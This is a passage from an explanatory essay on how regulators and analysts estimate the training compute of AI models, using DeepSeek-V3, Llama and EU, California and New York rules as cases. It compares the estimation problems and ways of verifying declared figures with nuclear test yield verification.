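The hardware method uses the 2.664 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its main training run, or about 54 days on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made for export to China. It has slower connections between chips but the same peak speed, which is 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice as much with less precise 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek used a mixture of formats and did much of the heaviest arithmetic in 8 bits.

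In a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put the usual utilisation for language models between 20 and 60 percent. Over that range, the second formula gives:

| Assumed utilisation | Using the 16-bit peak | Using the 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| 35% | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 4.7 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
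| 60% | 5.7 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The highest figure is six times the lowest and exceeds the EU threshold, although all the figures assume the same chips and hours. The two methods agree if the chips ran at about 35 percent of their 16-bit peak. That utilisation is plausible, but an analyst who chooses it because it makes the methods agree can no longer use one to check the other. Evernden and Marsh lost their independent check in the same way when they chose the bias that made P waves match surface waves.

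### How large the errors are

The two methods give similar answers when developers disclose everything needed. When some inputs have to be guessed, the answers still differ by at most a factor of 2, according to earlier work by Jaime Sevilla that Erben and colleagues cite. Sevilla is one of Erben's three co-authors and directs Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of AI models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that includes the extra work of processing long texts.

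The European Commission's guidelines (2025) let developers use either method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 percent. This resembles the factor of 1.3 that American officials promised for CORRTEX, but the Commission attaches no probability to its margin. In one example, it assumes 50 percent utilisation. Applying the same assumption to DeepSeek-V3, with the hardware's peak 16-bit speed, gives an estimate 44 percent above the one calculated from the model's design.

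Outsiders usually have less information than DeepSeek published. An analyst might know only that a company used 100,000 H100 chips for a single training run. Erben and colleagues report that such runs usually last two to four months. With utilisation of 20 to 60 percent, the run would use between 1 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP. If both are 95 percent ranges and their errors are independent, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 1.9, close to the factor of 2 that officials quoted for Soviet tests. This uncertainty hardly matters here, because even the lowest estimate reaches California's threshold. It would be much harder to establish that all the chips worked on one model.

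It is harder to tell whether a model crosses a threshold when its estimated compute is close to it. The Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP as a rough test of whether a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be, which left nearly two in five of the candidates in doubt.

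### Random and systematic errors

Some errors vary from one model to the next, so they partly cancel in a comparison of many models. A run may last longer than an analyst guessed, or its chips may work more slowly than usual. Failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 lowered utilisation by only about 1 percent, though in a cluster of 100,000 chips one fails about every half hour.

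The more troublesome errors bias many estimates in the same direction. An analyst who assumes 16-bit arithmetic for a company that has moved to 8-bit will underestimate the training compute of all its new models if the utilisation figure stays the same. Where several jobs with different number formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format and accept that this may overestimate the total. Like the low bias correction of 1977, this method is reasonable for deciding whom to question but not reliable enough to support an accusation.

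Synthetic data, or training text generated by a model, causes an error in the other direction. The EU guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly available, including samples the developer discards. Suppose a developer generates ten answers for every one it keeps, using a model the same size as the one it is training. Generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 20 for each token kept, and training on that token requires another 6. The standard formula includes only the 6, less than a quarter of the total. Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem, because the model produces many attempts at a task before the training process rewards the better ones. Californian law explicitly counts reinforcement learning, but companies rarely publish how much they do.

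Undisclosed experiments inflate estimates based on hardware. Developers test many designs before the main run, and from outside, a cluster running failed experiments may look much like one training a single large model. The Commission leaves such experiments out of the legal total. An outsider who counts chips is therefore likely to overestimate that total, while one who counts tokens is likely to underestimate it, and averaging the two would give an accurate figure only by chance.

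### What counts as training compute

The choice of definition can change a figure for training compute by a factor of ten, whereas the definition of yield left room for only slight differences. Erben and colleagues give the example of a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. They recommend counting only the largest model, partly for practicality, which leaves the total at 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission wants to include the compute behind the combined parameters, which appears to bring the total to 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could use their rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, though they know of no evidence that this would become common.

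The Commission also excludes the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. New York's original law, by contrast, covered models distilled from a covered model, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, but the New York State Legislature dropped this from the definition when it rewrote the law in 2026. The same small model could therefore have been covered by the first version but not the second.

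Companies that adapt somebody else's model may not know how much compute was used to train it either. In the EU, they take on a provider's duties if their modification uses more than a third of that compute. If they cannot know or estimate the original figure and the original model carries systemic risk, they use a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

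The threshold is also in dispute. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but had not committed to doing so by April 2026.

### The argument over DeepSeek's bill

DeepSeek's technical report also estimated the model's training cost at $5.576 million, by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours, which included some later stages of training, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. In January 2025, when the company's next model drew worldwide attention, many commentators compared this figure with the billions that American companies were spending. Others thought the figure was far too low to be credible. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips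 of the H100's generation and had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

DeepSeek's total was the rental price of one training run and, as the company had stated, left out earlier research and experiments, so it is not comparable to the cost of the company's whole stock of chips. Treating 50,000 chips as the size of the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 would overestimate the model's training compute by a factor of about 24.

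The published figures for the run itself are consistent with each other, since together they imply an ordinary utilisation. This makes a careless understatement unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a deliberate one, because a company could easily have invented a figure for chip-hours that fitted the tokens and parameters. American analysts had the same difficulty with the yields that the Soviet Union supplied in June 1988.

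### Checking a declared figure

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth whether or not the testing country cooperates. AI training produces no comparable signal. It uses a lot of electricity, and satellites can photograph large data centres, but observers can't tell from power use or photographs which model the chips were training, or whether they were training one.

Erben and colleagues therefore begin with documents. A regulator could ask a developer for both kinds of estimate and compare them with a third based on electricity use. They suggest treating a discrepancy of more than a factor of 10 as evidence of non-compliance. This cautious standard gives a dishonest developer plenty of room to under-report. A company that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold, and the discrepancy would be less than a factor of 6. Erben and colleagues accept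 that comparing documents cannot detect well-prepared fraud.

Records from the cloud companies that rent out chips would be harder to falsify. They show how many chips a customer had and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the compute it used there. A developer could still split its work among several cloud companies or use its own data centres. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also need help from other governments.

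The method closest to seismology estimates compute from how well a model performs. Researchers have found that a model's errors fall predictably as compute increases, so they can infer the compute from test results. Erben and colleagues suggest using this method for spot checks and for finding undeclared training. But developers keep getting better performance from the same compute, and the method will overestimate how much an unusually efficient developer used, an error much like the magnitude bias.

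Some proposals go further and build measurement into the hardware. Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips should log their own activity for inspectors to read. Erben and colleagues think this could be highly effective, but it depends on technology that is not yet available. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify an international agreement on large-scale AI, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers.

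Of these authors, Baker draws most directly on nuclear precedents. His 2023 study looked for lessons for AI treaties in the whole record of nuclear arms control, a wider subject than yield estimation. Erben and colleagues cite him on detecting undeclared clusters, but their model for making cloud companies identify large customers comes from the EU's anti-money-laundering rules.

### Calibration and the choice of unit

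The treaty dispute's most useful lesson is about calibration. Outsiders learn about utilisation largely from companies that publish details, such as Meta and DeepSeek, and apply what they learn to companies that do not, much as analysts applied a formula from Nevada to tests in Kazakhstan. A counterpart to the Joint Verification Experiment would be a training run that inspectors metered on site while other analysts, without access to the readings, estimated its compute from electricity use, cloud records and the finished model's performance. This would show the size and direction of each method's errors.

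The measurement's results would go out of date sooner than those from Shagan River, where the rock stayed the same. AI developers change their chips, number formats and training methods within a year or two, and each company does so differently. A regulator would need to repeat the measurement regularly and at more than one company.

Legislators could also choose a quantity that is easier to observe. A threshold in chip-hours, like the limit on seismic magnitude that American officials considered in 1974, would need no conversion, but it would be strictest for developers who had slow chips or used them poorly. New York's original law also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), but judging by the DeepSeek argument, cost would have been no easier to agree on. California's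 Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether to change the state's definition of a frontier model, with the aim of making definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".
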